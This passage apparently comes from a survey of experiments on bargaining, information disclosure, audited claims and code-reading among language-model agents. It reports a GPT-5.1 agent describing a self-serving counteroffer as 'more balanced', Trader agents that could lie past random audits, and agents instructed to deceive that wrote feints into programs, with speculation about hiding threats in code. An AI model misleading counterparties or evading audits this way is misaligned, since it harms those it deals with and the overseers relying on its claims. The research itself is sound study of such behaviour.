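Messages made little difference to the outcome. When Liang and Xu removed them and left only numerical offers, agreement fell from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent and the share of the possible gain realised fell from 95 to 93 per cent. The choice of model mattered more. Buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. In the main comparison, the strongest models never agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, but the three models in the weakest tier did so in 19 per cent of their negotiations,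 from 3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 36 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

This is a test of signalling in Spence's sense, because a small order costs a high-demand buyer more than a low-demand one. The buyer can't show its sales records to prove that demand is low, so the test doesn't cover disclosure.

### When both sides know the truth

Erdogan and colleagues varied what agents knew about each other. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, mostly in games between copies of the same model. Under coarse information, the prompt gave an agent a hint about the other side, such as whether any price would benefit both. Under full information, the prompt gave the exact values. No agent had to prove anything or decide whether to disclose, so the experiment shows what happens after a disclosure that both sides believe.

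In one game, a buyer and a seller took turns naming a price for a single item, and the last message could only accept or reject. When only two messages were allowed, one side made the only offer, as A does in the running example. When sellers run by GPT-5.1 made that offer, they kept 69 per cent of the gain under coarse information and 97 per cent under full information. When they could only respond, their share fell from 27 per cent under coarse information to 0.4 per cent under full information. A responder that could choose would keep its limit secret, for the same reason that buyers gain nothing by proving exactly how much an item is worth to them.

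Knowing a rival's limit is most useful to an agent that can make a final offer. This helps to explain why informed agents did badly in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment. In two-message bargaining where the seller made the only offer, all ten models did better as sellers when they alone knew the exact values than when both sides had coarse information. When the buyer made the offer, the same knowledge gave the seller no advantage in nine of the ten models.

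With six messages, the agent that starts also makes the last offer. The game doesn't penalise delay, so under full information a perfectly rational starter would hold out for almost the whole gain. Grok 4.7 came close to this. Its sellers got 99 per cent of the gain when they started and 17 per cent when they didn't. Most models split the gain much more evenly, departing from equilibrium in the same direction as Liang and Xu's agents.

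Full information could also make agreements more likely but less even. With four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 per cent. The model's typical split went from roughly 70–30 to roughly 94–6, judging by the average evenness score.

In the auction game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In the trading game, two agents exchanged units of two goods that they valued differently. The table shows what percentage of the possible gain the agents achieved.

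| Game | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 64 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97 | 62 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 92 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 98 | 91 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72 | 86 |

Full information reduced the gains from auctions for nine of the ten models. Suppose everyone knows that an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If the seller asks for 70 and the buyer bids 50, each hoping for most of the gain, they do not trade and lose the gain of 40. Incompatible demands like these cause commitment races, although the agents here had no private information left.

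In the trading game, exact values helped some models find better exchanges, but others used them to make counteroffers that gained them less than the other side lost. In a further test with four models, a mediator proposed an exchange that needed both agents' acceptance. It came close to the largest possible gain when it knew the exact values. When the agents negotiated the same exchanges directly, they did better with coarse information than with exact values. This is some evidence for disclosing exact values to a neutral third party instead of to the rival, though the mediator's instructions also differed from the agents', since it was told to maximise the total gain.

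An agent that has the facts can also challenge a misleading claim. In one trade under full information, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", although it raised its own share of the gain from 27 to 93 per cent. The other agent, which could do the same calculation, objected and got a more even deal.

### Claims that an auditor can check

An agent may be able to check some of its rival's claims without learning everything the rival knows. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested this with GPT-4.1 playing both a Trader that proposes financial trades and a Risk Manager that approves or rejects them. Only the Trader knows a trade's purpose and whether it stays within the agreed risk limits. The Trader can attach a short text and claims in a fixed format, for example that the trade is a hedge or that its risk is within the limit. The Risk Manager audits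 some proposals at random, and the Trader incurs a penalty if an audit fails.

This is closer to a bond that the Trader loses only if it lies. It is not verifiable disclosure in the strict sense, because the Trader can make a false claim.

Bańka and Chudziak focused on trades that obeyed the limits but came close to them, and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times. When the Trader attached no claims, the Risk Manager approved about 9 per cent of these trades if it never audited and none if it always did. When the Trader attached claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96 per cent however often it audited.

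Much of this difference follows from the experiment's rules, which required the Risk Manager to reject borderline trades that came without claims. The designers thus built in the inference that silence is bad news, which buyers facing a silent seller make for themselves.

The claims also worked just as well without audits. The combined payoff was 1.64 when the Risk Manager never audited and 1.54 when it always did, partly because audits were costly. Bańka and Chudziak nevertheless argue that the threat of an audit keeps the Trader honest. Under their formula, if honest and false reports are equally costly to write, lying gives the Trader a higher expected payoff unless the chance of detection is at least the reward for approval divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. In the tests that followed, the Risk Manager audited 30 per cent of proposals, so the chance of detection was at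 most 30 per cent.

| Reward for approval | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter lying | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0% |

Almost no approved trades broke the limits, although a Trader that cared only about its payoff would have lied in the first two cases, and most of its lies would have gone undetected. GPT-4.1 was apparently more honest than its incentives required, perhaps because of its training or the wording of the prompt. A model trained to make a profit, like Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargainers, might behave differently.

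Bańka and Chudziak also found that checking one random claim per audit was about as safe as checking all four. They see this as evidence of deterrence, but an honest Trader would produce the same result. The experiment assumes that audits are always accurate and that the claims reveal nothing the Risk Manager could exploit. It never tests a Trader that explains itself only in free text, so its results don't separate the effect of the fixed format from that of the extra information.

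### Promises and instructions that bind

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* trains agents that can propose plans and choose whether to commit to them. The agents are not language models and learn by trial and error in simple games. They earned more than agents trained with competing methods, which suggests that agents can learn to use binding promises. But the experiment assumes that the game enforces every commitment, so it doesn't test whether agents can make their own promises binding.

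The owner of a language-model agent can make a weaker kind of commitment by choosing the agent's instructions. Because more patient bargainers get a larger share in Rubinstein's model, an owner might gain by telling its agent to bargain as if delay mattered less than it does. Liang and Xu tested this by varying the discount factor in one side's prompt while keeping the other side's at 0.9. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when told it was 0.9. Exaggerating patience helped buyers less reliably. With the same true discount factor, it worked best for only three models, while two did best when instructed to be less patient than their owners.

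Instructing an agent to be patient works only if the rival knows about the instruction, as with the bet that Schelling's buyer makes. In this experiment, each agent's prompt stated as a fact how patient the other had been instructed to be. In a real bargain, the owner would have to prove which instructions its agent had received.

### Reading the rival's code

In the bargaining experiments above, neither agent could see the other's private reasoning. If GPT-5.1 could have read Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning, it would have seen that its offer of 25 was profitable for the seller, and the two might have traded. But it would also have learned that the seller's cost was 22.4, and could have offered barely more than that.

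Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied agents that write programs for each other to read. To test whether language models understand such programs, they first asked twelve models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code, so it relied little on those names. Models made more mistakes with programs that choose at random.

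This accuracy could be useful to B, which should open its files only if A's promise not to strike is at least 2/3 likely to hold. Suppose B reads A's program correctly 88 per cent of the time, whether or not the program is peaceful. If B concludes that the program is peaceful, it should open its files as long as it thought this was at least 21 per cent likely before reading. But nobody wrote the 239 strategies to mislead a reader, and A might write its program to do so. The test also covers only behaviour towards an opponent that always cooperates, and B needs to know more than that.

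Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other in two games. These were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent takes one. In each of ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, and turned it into Python code. During play, each program could also read the other's code and respond to it.

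Agents received one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helps. The instructions shaped the programs:

- Cooperative agents relied heavily on defences against exploitation and were the main ones to copy their opponent's strategy directly.
- Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only their programs contained feints.
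- Agents told simply to maximise their score mixed exploitation with defence.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that deceptive agents did not score substantially higher than their opponents in either game.

The experiment puts program equilibrium into practice but differs from the theory in two important ways. Tennenholtz's players cannot change their programs after submitting them, whereas these agents can write a peaceful program in one stage and a hostile one in the next. They also meet repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even between agents that cannot read each other's code. Both agents know all the payoffs, so neither has private information to disclose or that its code could expose. The same model writes every program, so the deceivers are no more skilled than the agents they try to fool. A stronger model might hide a threat in code that a weaker one would judge safe.
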